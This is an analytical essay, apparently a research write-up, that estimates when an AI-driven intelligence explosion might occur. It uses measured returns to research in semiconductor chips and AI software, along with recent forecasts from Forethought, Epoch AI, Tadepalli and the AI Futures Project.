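
The ranges for crops come from two ways of counting the research. The paper's only estimate lower than the one for chips is a negative value for cotton, where research productivity rose.

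Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, where it declined by 5.3% a year. But chips were improving by 35% a year and the economy's productivity by about 1.5%, so each percentage point of improvement reduced research productivity much more in the economy than in chips. Bloom and colleagues attribute the rapid fall in research productivity in chips to rapid growth in chip research, which demand for better computers made worthwhile.

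The other values of g cannot be compared directly with the threshold of 2, because doubling corn yields does not make plant breeders think twice as fast. But they show that chips are an unusually favourable case. The model would have no singularity if computers had been as hard to improve as crops.

### Why the date barely moves

When chips and research effort both grow steadily, g depends only on how long each takes to double. If chips double every D years and research effort every H years, then

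β = D/H and g = 2^(D/H).

Between 1971 and 2014, chips doubled about five times as often as the research effort that went into them, so g is well below 2. With D at 2 years and H at 10.3 years, β is 0.19, g is 1.14 and the returns to research, r, are about 5.2.

Research productivity fell eighteenfold while the number of transistors rose three-million-fold. In the model, AI researchers speed up as the chips do. At that rate of decline, the second doubling after the handover needs 2.3 subjective years instead of 2, which takes just under 14 calendar months instead of 12. The third needs 2.6 subjective years and takes almost 8 months instead of 6. By the time computers had improved another three-million-fold, a doubling would need 36 subjective years but take only about six minutes of calendar time, so the extra difficulty becomes large only after the waits have become too short for it to matter.

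For g to reach 2, research effort would have had to rise three-million-fold. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early version of the study, counts 25 doublings since the early 1970s. It says it is unsurprising that another doubling should take 25 times as many researchers when chips are already 32 million times as dense. Those figures also give a g of 1.14.

### Disputes over the figure of 18

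The estimate depends on which research counts. Intel's budget paid for much more than packing transistors more tightly. Semiconductors accounted for 75% of its patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, the estimated rise in effort fell to a factor of 8. It was 26 with a broader definition and 347 for Intel alone. The Intel figure mostly reflects the growth of a young company, whose research in 1971 was 0.4% of the industry total.

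Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, go further and show that four assumptions together could reverse the result. The first is the patent weighting, which leaves an 8-fold increase in effective research effort. If half of the remaining research served other uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells and sensors, the increase falls to 4-fold. If the most talented people also left for software and the average researcher produced a quarter as many ideas, the increase disappears. If ageing, bureaucratic firms then made each researcher half as productive, ideas would have become twice as easy to find. Guzey and colleagues offer this as a test of robustness, and think it extremely unlikely that the effort needed per doubling stayed constant.

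| Research counted | Change in effort, 1971–2014 | g | Singularity after (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four of Guzey's assumptions | halved | 0.97 | 3.9 |
| The first three | none | 1 | 4.0 |
| The first two | 4-fold | 1.07 | 4.3 |
| Weighted by semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 1.10 | 4.5 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 1.14 | 4.7 |
| Broader definition | 26-fold | 1.16 | 4.8 |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 1.31 | 5.8 |

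Whether research effort per doubling has halved or risen 26-fold since 1971 determines, for economists, whether ideas are getting harder to find, but it changes the date of the model's singularity by less than a year.

Guzey and colleagues also object to the definition of an idea. If an idea were defined as adding a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage, research productivity would have risen 64,197-fold. This is a serious objection to general claims about ideas, but it doesn't affect g, which depends only on how much research each doubling took.

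Research outside the chip industry is harder to account for. Discoveries in materials science, for example, may have helped chipmakers without appearing in their budgets. Bloom and colleagues think such help doesn't undermine their conclusion, because it would make research productivity look better than it was, and they still find a decline. It matters more for a forecast of the singularity. If AI systems sped up chip research while other sciences kept their old pace, chip designers would get less outside help per subjective year, and g would be higher than the historical figure. Even if the true rise in effort was ten times as large, at 180-fold, g would be 1.27 and the singularity would come after 5.5 years.

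### Transistors, speed and tools

In the model, researchers must think twice as fast after each doubling, but Bloom and colleagues counted transistors. Transistor counts kept growing after serial speed stalled in the mid-2000s. If serial speed doubled only once every ten years while research effort kept growing at its historical rate, D would be almost as long as H, g would be 1.96, and the singularity would come after nearly 500 years. This calculation is too pessimistic because it counts all of the industry's research as effort to raise serial speed, a goal the industry had largely stopped pursuing. But it shows how much the early date depends on turning transistors into speed.

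If additional transistors run more AI researchers instead of faster ones, the parallel penalty, λ, applies. The historical r of 5.2 already includes duplicated work among human researchers, so the penalty delays the singularity without preventing it. By the smooth formula, the singularity comes after 3.6 years if λ is 1 and after 7.2 years if it is 0.5. If AI researchers get faster instead, past duplication means the singularity comes sooner. Bloom and colleagues repeated their analysis with λ at 0.75 and found that research productivity fell by only 5.1% a year, which gives a g of 1.11 and a singularity after 4.5 years in the stepwise model.

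An eighteenfold increase in research effort was enough partly because engineers in 2014 had vastly faster computers than engineers in 1971, so the figure may understate how much harder each doubling became. AI engineers who sped up along with their computers would lose this advantage. A simulation that took them a subjective week before a doubling would still take a subjective week afterwards, because the engineers and the computer would both be twice as fast.

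The measured β therefore has to rise by ε, the strength of the loop between computers and chip research from the previous section. Yudkowsky's guess about Intel implied an ε of 0.012, which delays the singularity by about three weeks. If ε is 0.5, g is 1.62 and the singularity comes after 10.5 years. If ε is above about 0.81, there is no singularity. Jed, the commenter who had worked at Intel, estimated an ε of roughly 1 for chip design but assumed no gain in manufacturing, so the value for the whole industry could be above or below 0.81.

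Research spending also pays for equipment, and dividing it by wages counts that equipment as extra people. A handover would speed up only the labour. If doubling the speed of labour with the same equipment raised the pace of research by a factor of √2 instead of 2, the threshold for g would fall to 1.41. At the historical g of 1.14, the singularity would again come after 10.5 years. Halving the contribution of AI labour in this way would delay the singularity far more than any of the disputed changes to the figure of 18.

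### Chips since 2020

Research spending has recently grown faster than it did on average between 1971 and 2014. The market research firm IC Insights put the industry's total at $68.4 billion in 2020, according to Evertiq's *Industry R&D spending to rise 4% after 2020 record*. In 2021 the ten largest spenders accounted for $52.6 billion, or about 65% of the total, according to I-Connect007's *Semiconductor R&D Spending to Rise 9% After Hitting Record in 2021*. That implies a total of about $81 billion. In 2023 Taiwanese companies spent $14.2 billion, or 14.4% of the total, according to figures from another research firm, TechInsights, reported by Digitimes. That implies a total of about $99 billion and, if TechInsights and IC Insights counted in the same way, growth of 13% a year since 2020. TechSpot reports that the 20 largest companies alone spent nearly $99 billion in 2024, 17% more than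 the year before.

These are dollar totals. Dividing them by rising wages would lower both growth rates, so using them directly overstates g.

The research group Epoch AI tracks the performance per dollar of AI chips. From 2023 to 2025 it rose by about 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. The measure covers 24 chips, weighted by spending. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a switch to less precise arithmetic doesn't count as progress in itself. But it uses peak performance from specification sheets, and prices that include Nvidia's profit margin. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

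Two other measures show slower progress. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, measured the speed of each chip rather than its performance per dollar. An older and broader Epoch AI dataset of graphics processors gave a doubling time of 2.46 years for performance per dollar. The table combines these doubling times with the two growth rates of research spending and sets w equal to the doubling time in each row.

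| Chip doubling time (years) | g if research grows 13% a year | Singularity after (years) | g if research grows 17% a year | Singularity after (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.23 | 4.4 | 1.31 | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | 1.32 | 6.8 | 1.43 | 8.1 |
| 2.46 | 1.35 | 7.6 | 1.47 | 9.3 |

With these figures, g is clearly higher than the historical 1.14 but well below 2. In the first row, the singularity comes about as early as it does with the historical data, because a shorter first doubling offsets the higher g.

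A few years of data cannot establish a trend in g. Research spending leads to products years later, so part of the recent increase may have gone toward chips that were not yet on sale in 2025. Companies also raise their research budgets because the market is booming, whether or not the next doubling has become harder. Nvidia's research spending rose by 47% in 2024, to $12.5 billion. With a doubling time of 1.7 years, that growth would make g 1.93 and put the singularity 45 years away. But this calculation has the same flaw as the one for Intel alone, because a company that is growing and entering new markets needs more researchers even if doublings are not getting harder.

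With the higher g, other obstacles can more easily delay or prevent a singularity. If only half of the benefit of faster labour reaches chip research, the threshold is 1.41. The case with a 1.7-year doubling time and 17% growth in research then reaches a singularity after 22 years instead of 4.9, and the two slower cases with 17% growth never reach one.

Physical limits could raise g further. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that denser circuits are harder to cool, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Averages over 43 years cannot show how difficulty changes near such limits. The change may not be regular, since Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of cancer research rose until the mid-1980s and then fell.

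Suppose g starts at 1.14 and rises by 0.1 with each further doubling. It passes 2 after ten doublings, so there is no singularity. Computers still become a thousand times faster within 5.7 years, compared with 4.7 years if g stays at 1.14.

### The same data as evidence against a singularity

Thorstad cites the eighteenfold fall in research productivity as a reason to doubt that AI systems could improve themselves explosively. In Thorstad's view, the fishing-out effect comes from the problem, not the researcher, so AI researchers would face the same declining returns as humans. Thorstad also argues that even a slow decline would become very large over many rounds of improvement, and that the growth in labour and money that sustained Moore's law cannot continue.

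The calculation assumes the first point, because it uses the same g for AI researchers as for humans. The decline compounds, but the researchers' speed compounds faster, so the historical g delays the four-year singularity by only eight months.

Thorstad is right that human effort cannot grow like this forever. If the workforce stopped growing, each doubling would take 14% longer than the last, and after ten doublings the next would take almost eight years. In the model, AI labour replaces further growth in the human workforce. The data on chips cannot show whether AI systems will be able to do all of that work.

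Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. The largest processors had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible. Thorstad cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. Exponential growth in intelligence would then require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

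The speed explosion doesn't depend on intelligence rising with hardware. A population of very fast engineers with human-level ability would produce a singularity in computer speed. But Thorstad disputes the claim that AI systems will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and the calculation doesn't rebut that part of Thorstad's case.

The argument would affect the speed model if owners could not use better hardware to make the same mind faster and had to make each mind smarter instead. Suppose that each doubling of hardware adds a fixed amount to AI researchers' output, equal to their total output at the handover, so that output rises as 1, 2, 3, 4 instead of 1, 2, 4, 8. With g at 1.14, the waits between doublings shrink to just under eight months around the seventh doubling and then lengthen, so there is no singularity. A thousandfold gain in computer speed takes 8.7 years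 instead of 4.7. Owners could avoid some of this slowdown by using the new hardware to run more researchers of the same ability, though some of the work would be duplicated.

More recent measurements partly support Thorstad. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020, while the best score on an index of AI capabilities has risen in a straight line. The score rose 6 points a year with ordinary models and has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. So the pace can more than double without a matching jump in the growth of training compute. The points on this index are like Elo ratings in chess and do not measure how much research a system can do.

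Thorstad invites defenders of the singularity to name a relevant quantity that does grow exponentially. One candidate is the number of AI workers of a given ability that a fixed budget can pay for. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which Thompson also co-authored, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for leading models in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, though benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to research ability. Chips improve in value for money by 49% a year, which accounts for between a sixth and a quarter of the fall, measured in doublings. The rest comes from more efficient algorithms and competition between suppliers.

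## AI software: measured returns to research

More efficient algorithms can speed up research without new hardware, because they let the same computers run more AI researchers. A better chip helps only after a factory has made it and someone has paid for it. Forethought argued in a 2025 report that better software might be enough for an intelligence explosion, in response to sceptics who had often doubted that AI systems could improve chips fast enough. In that report, "software" means everything except the hardware: a model's structure, its training method, the data, and the prompts and tools around it.

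The models use A for software efficiency, the amount of work that a fixed stock of computers can do. Ord calls the resulting growth a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the AI systems become more numerous without becoming smarter. Ord treats it as a rough lower limit on what could happen, since AI systems could also put some of their effort into raising intelligence.

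### The condition for acceleration

Most of this work uses Jones's equation from 1995:

dA/dt = θ·I^λ·A^(1 − β).

Here, I is research effort, θ is a constant, λ is the parallel penalty and β is the difficulty exponent. If the stock of computers is fixed, research effort after the handover is proportional to A, so growth accelerates if r = λ/β is above 1. For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, progress is 23% faster after each doubling of A, so each doubling takes 81% as long as the one before.

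The parallel penalty applies to extra copies but not to extra speed, because a faster researcher can finish one idea before starting the next. With λ at 0.5, a thousandfold gain in efficiency makes research 32 times faster if it all goes into extra copies, but could make it a thousand times faster if it all goes into speed and experiments keep up.

Owners could also split the gain between the speed and number of researchers. If each doubling of efficiency multiplies the researchers' speed by 2^s and their number by 2^(1 − s), then s + (1 − s)λ replaces λ in the condition. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.6, extra copies alone do not produce a singularity, but one occurs if more than a fifth of each doubling goes into speed (s above 0.2). Forethought mentions quantization as one way to gain speed. It stores the numbers inside a model less precisely so that the model produces text faster.

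### From returns to a date

If research loses nothing by being done in parallel (λ = 1), g is 2^(1/r), and the stepwise formula T = w/(1 − g/2) becomes

T = w / (1 − 2^(1/r − 1)).

The table gives both dates as multiples of w, the length of the first doubling.

| r | g | Thousandfold gain after | Singularity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.15 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.59 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
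| 1.2 | 1.78 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 1.05 | 1.94 | 8.7 | 31 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | none |
| 0.8 | 2.38 | 25 | none |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1,023 | none |

Historical data for chips gave an r of about 5, and at that level even a large error in r has little effect on the date of the singularity. Cutting r from 5 to 2 delays it by about the time the first doubling takes, while cutting r from 1.2 to 1.05 delays it by more than twenty times that. Most estimates for software fall in the range where the date is this sensitive to small changes in r.

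With a parallel penalty, the exponent in the formula becomes λ(1/r − 1). At r = 1.5, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 delays the singularity from 4.8 to 9.2 times the length of the first doubling.

The length of the first doubling matters just as much. Forethought roughly guesses that a doubling would take a month or two soon after the handover, whereas software efficiency now doubles about every nine months, by one recent estimate. With r at 1.2, the singularity comes after nine months if the first doubling takes one month, and after almost seven years if it takes nine months.

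### Epoch AI's estimates of 2024

The simplest way to estimate r, already used for chips, is to divide the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of research effort. In Jones's equation, this works when A and I both grow at steady rates. The percentage growth rate of A, θ·I^λ·A^(−β), is then constant, so λ times the growth rate of I equals β times the growth rate of A. The growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of I is therefore λ/β, which is r.

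In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of Epoch AI tested this shortcut against more careful statistics. Their best data were for Stockfish, a free chess program. They converted its rating gains between 2013 and 2024 into efficiency gains, treating about 99 rating points as equivalent to a doubling of computing power. They measured research effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out changes to the program.

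Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the simple ratio is 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation to the full history, allowing for random jumps, they got 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. A ratio of 2.4 implies a singularity after three times as long as the first doubling takes. A ratio of 0.825 implies no singularity, but the estimate is too close to 1, given its standard error, to rule one out.

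The shortcut fails if growth in yearly effort is a poor guide to growth in accumulated research. For example, a project that runs a hundred tests every day has done twice as much research after two years as after one, and twice as much again after four. Its software may therefore keep improving even though daily effort stays constant. The simple ratio divides this improvement by the growth in effort, which is zero, and gives an infinite r.

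The Stockfish fit also gives separate values for λ (0.39) and β (0.48). If AI research had the same exponents, extra copies alone would not produce a singularity, but one would occur if more than about 14% of each doubling went into speed. The comparison is loose because the chess data are counts of tests rather than researchers.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress. They measured effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject. One average cannot determine all the unknowns in the equation, so they started from a deliberately vague assumption, that r had a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37.5, and updated it with the data.

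| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Simple ratio | r (90% range) | Singularity at central r (first doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | 5.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | 4.4 |
| Logic-problem solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | 2.6 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | 21 |

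The row for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, measures how much experience they need rather than how much computing power. Only the solvers' range lies entirely above 1, and their two-year doubling time wasn't measured directly. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from the usual two years for Moore's law and a study which found that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. They call their conclusions for all four fields tentative.

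### Forethought's range

Forethought built on these results in March 2025. It gave the most weight to computer vision among the fields Epoch had studied, and added a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems had become 28% more efficient each year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States had grown by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4, which Forethought advises readers to take "with an especially large grain of salt".

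Forethought then raised its estimate of r to account for two omissions in studies of training efficiency. The studies leave out improvements made after training, such as better prompting or faster text generation, whose benefits multiply those of better training. They also miss most of the new abilities that software gives AI systems. Forethought judged that correcting each omission might double r, and settled on a range of about 1 to 4.

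All these data come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year. For a future with a fixed stock of computers, Forethought lowered its range to about 0.5 to 2. The singularity comes after 3.4 times the length of the first doubling at the top of this range, while each doubling takes twice as long as the last at the bottom.

### Newer estimates

The next estimates were meant to apply more closely to the language models that would probably do the research. In the 2025 Epoch AI newsletter *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill put r at 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a simulation study from the same year, used a central value of 1.2.

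*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts computing power as research effort alongside people, and weights each input by its share of research spending. This assumes that a company spends its budget well, so that an extra dollar brings the same progress whichever input it buys. An input's share of spending then shows how much a 1% increase in it adds to research effort. Algorithmic efficiency, staff and computing power for experiments each roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1.

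This result depends heavily on the efficiency estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year once all stages of development are included. With the same growth in effort, r would be 2.1 and the singularity would come after 3.3 times the length of the first doubling. The estimate of r could also be too high. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on running AI coding assistants had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that research effort now grows much faster than threefold a year.

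While AI systems do only part of the research, an r above 1 is not enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would do so now if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising.

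*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate. It starts from an objection to Jones's equation, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do at all. While humans still do some of the tasks, a singularity requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough.

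For efficiency, Tadepalli combined four measurements and divided the result by the growth in staff at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. The table also shows what each measurement would imply on its own.

| Evidence | Efficiency gain per year | Weight | r | Singularity after (first doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running language models | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 | 6.0 |
| Computing needed to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 | 11 |
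| Computing needed to train vision models | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 | 23 |
| Gains that don't depend on a model's scale | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 | none |
| Combined | 2.5-fold | | 1.07 | 23 |

On the combined figure, efficiency doubles about every 9 months, while staff doubles about every 9.7 months. The ratio of staff doubling time to efficiency doubling time is barely above 1, and lowering it by about 6% would remove the singularity from the model.

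Tadepalli's equivalent of r for capability is 3.45, further above 1 than the figure for efficiency, although its range, from 0.60 to 8.22, also includes values below 1. In simulations with random values for each uncertain quantity, efficiency improved fast enough in 56% of cases, capability in 85%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli's model never reaches full automation. If AI systems did all the research, as they do after the handover in the simpler models, only the condition on efficiency would remain.

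A 2026 working paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek extends the feedback loop to the whole economy. Better AI raises output, and part of that output pays for more computers and data. Cunningham and colleagues use the paper's method to show that growth can accelerate if the strengths of the separate loops add up to more than 1. Once AI systems do all the research, the software loop contributes r, so an r of only 0.8 is enough if the loops through spending on computers and data contribute more than 0.2. As in Solomonoff's model, a budget that grows with success can produce a singularity where a fixed budget would not.

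### What the ranges imply

| Estimate | r (range) | Singularity at central r (first doublings) | At the ends of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, growing computing power | 1–4 | – | none to 2.5 |
| Forethought, fixed computing power | 0.5–2 | – | none to 3.4 |
| Forethought's simulation study | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 9.2 | none to 2.5 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 7.5 | none to 3.3 |
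| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 3.6 | 23 to 2.6 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | about 1 | none | – |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 23 | none to 2.9 |

At the upper ends of these ranges, the time to the singularity is between 2.5 and 3.4 times as long as the first doubling takes. These dates are close together because no value of r can bring the multiple below 2. Most of the lower ends give no singularity.

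The central estimate of 23 first doublings is a poor forecast, because most of the probability is either on a much earlier singularity or on none at all. Tadepalli's simulated values of r closely follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Converting that curve into dates with λ = 1 gives a 23% chance of a singularity within five first doublings, an 18% chance between five and ten, about a 15% chance after ten, and a 44% chance of no singularity.

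Erdil and colleagues, Forethought and Tadepalli all use the same nine-month doubling time for computer vision, so their rows are not fully independent, and their agreement is little evidence that the figure is right.

Even a correct estimate of today's r might not hold later. Forethought expects r to fall eventually, reaching zero at the physical limit of what a fixed stock of computers can do. It sees no good reason to think the first AI systems able to take over the research will already be close to that limit. If AI systems took over the research earlier, there would be less time for r to fall below 1 beforehand.

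### Whose research counts

Estimating r requires measuring research effort, and researchers disagree about whom to include. Tadepalli counts the staff of leading companies. According to the same paper, the number of research and engineering staff across the whole sector grows by only about 23% a year. Using that growth rate, r would be 4.4 instead of 1.07, and the singularity would come after 2.4 times the length of the first doubling instead of 23 times.

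Neither count of researchers is clearly right. Company staff lists leave out university researchers whose work the companies use, and include people who do no research. A count of the whole sector includes many people who don't work on the most advanced models. Erdil and colleagues note that narrow counts tend to grow faster in a young field because they start from a lower base. Researchers' average ability may also change as a field expands.

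Choosing the measure that best fits the data on progress often fails when effort and output both rise smoothly. Erdil and colleagues tried it with Bloom's data on the US economy from 1948 to 2014, in which effort and output have a correlation of 0.974. The 66 yearly observations were worth about three independent ones for separating λ from β. The fit could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Erdil and colleagues make a similar criticism of the other cases in Bloom's study, including chips.

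They answer the strongest form of this doubt with evidence from chess, where the number of tests varied more and had a statistically detectable effect. This evidence could still mislead if volunteers run more tests when the program is already improving quickly, because progress would then affect the amount of testing as well as result from it.

### Experiments on growing computing budgets

AI researchers learn much of what they know by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work outside the final training of its products. Computing power and the number of researchers grew together, so their effects are hard to separate in past data. Chan and colleagues warn that computing power may have driven or enabled some of the gains that these estimates credit to software research.

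The correction can be large enough to move r below the threshold of 1. Ho and Whitfill suggest measuring research effort with a weight of two thirds on computing power and one third on staff. With Tadepalli's figure for efficiency, this measure lowers r from 1.07 to 0.80. Research could slow further if the stock of computers stays fixed after the handover.

Forethought gives several replies. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. A large AI workforce could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and study the results more closely. It could also concentrate on prompting and other methods that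 need little computing power. But Forethought concedes that these workarounds may be slower than having more computers, in which case r would still fall.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

A new algorithm may save far more computation in a large model than in a small one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, measured this by retraining older designs with and without particular innovations. The innovations they could account for made training 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Of that gain, changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and the other innovations contributed a factor of 2.6.

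If computing power stopped growing, researchers could no longer gain by scaling up algorithms whose benefits grow with scale. Forethought raises a related concern that each new scale may have brought its own easy discoveries. In Tadepalli's data, the gains that don't depend on scale imply an r of only 0.10, about a tenth of what a singularity requires.

One answer is that leading companies already work at large scale, so they get the full benefit of algorithms that help only large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite rates of progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the leading models. Dividing these rates by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth gives an r of 0.47 and 1.07, respectively. The higher value applies if researchers could have found the same improvements without a steady increase in computing power, but past data cannot show whether they could have.

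Another difficulty is that most studies measure the compute needed to train a model, while the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run it. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows how similar the returns are for training and running. The difference seems modest in Tadepalli's figures, which give an r of 1.15 for training language models and 1.36 for running them. But the second figure comes from a small set of freely available models over about a year and a half.

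Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now provide the most useful evidence. AI companies could give randomly chosen teams more researchers or computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheaper test, asking research managers how much faster their teams would advance with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

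## Recent forecasts: how far the dates move

With an estimate of r, a forecaster can work out whether progress would speed up or slow down after the handover. A calendar date also depends on when the handover happens and how fast research runs right after it. Forecasters disagree about all of these, and in 2026 some moved their dates by a year or more without changing their view of how quickly research gets harder.

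### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's simulation study, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, starts at the handover and leaves its date open. An AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and its stock of computers stops growing. In the notation of the previous section, software efficiency, A, follows

dA/dt = θ·I^λ·A^(1 − β), with I = L^α·C^(1 − α).

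Research effort, I, combines the labour of the AI researchers, L, with the computing power for experiments, C. A 1% increase in labour raises effort by α%. Because L is proportional to A and C is constant, each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before. The returns to research are r = λα/β, and doublings again get faster if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1.

Davidson and Houlden also assume a ceiling on software improvement. Each doubling lowers r by the same amount until r reaches zero at the ceiling, so nothing in the model goes to infinity. They therefore report how many years of ordinary AI progress fit into one year. They count a tenfold rise in effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) as one year of progress, and assume that half of recent progress came from software. Three years of progress is then a thousandfold gain, which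 would take six years through software alone at its recent pace.

The simulation draws its inputs at random from wide ranges. Software progress initially speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. The median r is 1.2, ranging from 0.4 to 3.6, and the ceiling is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. The simulation gives about a 60% chance of fitting at least three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in ten years.

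Those percentages combine the effect of difficulty with the effects of every other factor. The table shows the effect of difficulty alone, using solutions to the same equations with only β changing. The initial speed-up stays at 8, the ceiling at ten orders of magnitude, and λα at an illustrative 0.3. These runs are not in Forethought's study.

| β | Initial r | Thousandfold software gain after | Years of progress in the first year |
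|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 6.9 years | 1.6 |
| 0.43 | 0.7 | 16 months | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 8 months | 4.2 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 6 months | 7.9 |
| 0.083 | 3.6 | 5 months | 10 (the ceiling) |

Raising r from 1.2 to 3.6 brings the thousandfold gain forward by only about three months, while lowering it from 1.2 to 0.4 delays the gain by more than six years. For this milestone, an error in r matters mainly if the true value is below 1.

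At the median r of 1.2, nearly all of the progress comes from the initial eightfold speed-up, and acceleration adds very little. Acceleration ends after about six doublings, when r has fallen below 1, and the shortest doubling takes only 11% less time than the first. If every doubling took as long as the first, the first year would contain 4.0 years of progress instead of 4.2. With r at 1.2, a twofold initial speed-up gives one year of progress in the first year, and a 32-fold speed-up gives 7.6 years.

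Forethought also compares its results with *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Forethought roughly estimates that the scenario fits six years of progress into the eight months after AI systems surpass the best human programmers, and it puts the chance of a faster explosion at about 20%. In the runs above, six years of progress take 9.3 months if r is 2 and 6.5 months if r is 3.6, so matching the scenario requires an r well above the median.

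The distance to the ceiling is the least certain input. Replying to comments on LessWrong, Forethought's author accepted that the range for this distance should be much wider, which would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. A higher ceiling would prolong the acceleration if r starts above 1, but would have much less effect on the first year of a run in which r starts below 1.

### The AI Futures model

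The AI Futures Project forecasts both the handover and what follows it. The milestone closest to the handover is the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. A later milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually every task.

AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed smaller gains from AI before that point. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. They did so because measurements showed faster progress in coding, and because Kokotajlo had lowered the task length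 an AI system would have to handle from three years of human work to one. Neither change concerns how much research each doubling needs.

The latest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4%.

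All the forecasters in the group now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028. The exact date depends on the method. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Extrapolating the speed-up that staff reported gave mid-2028.

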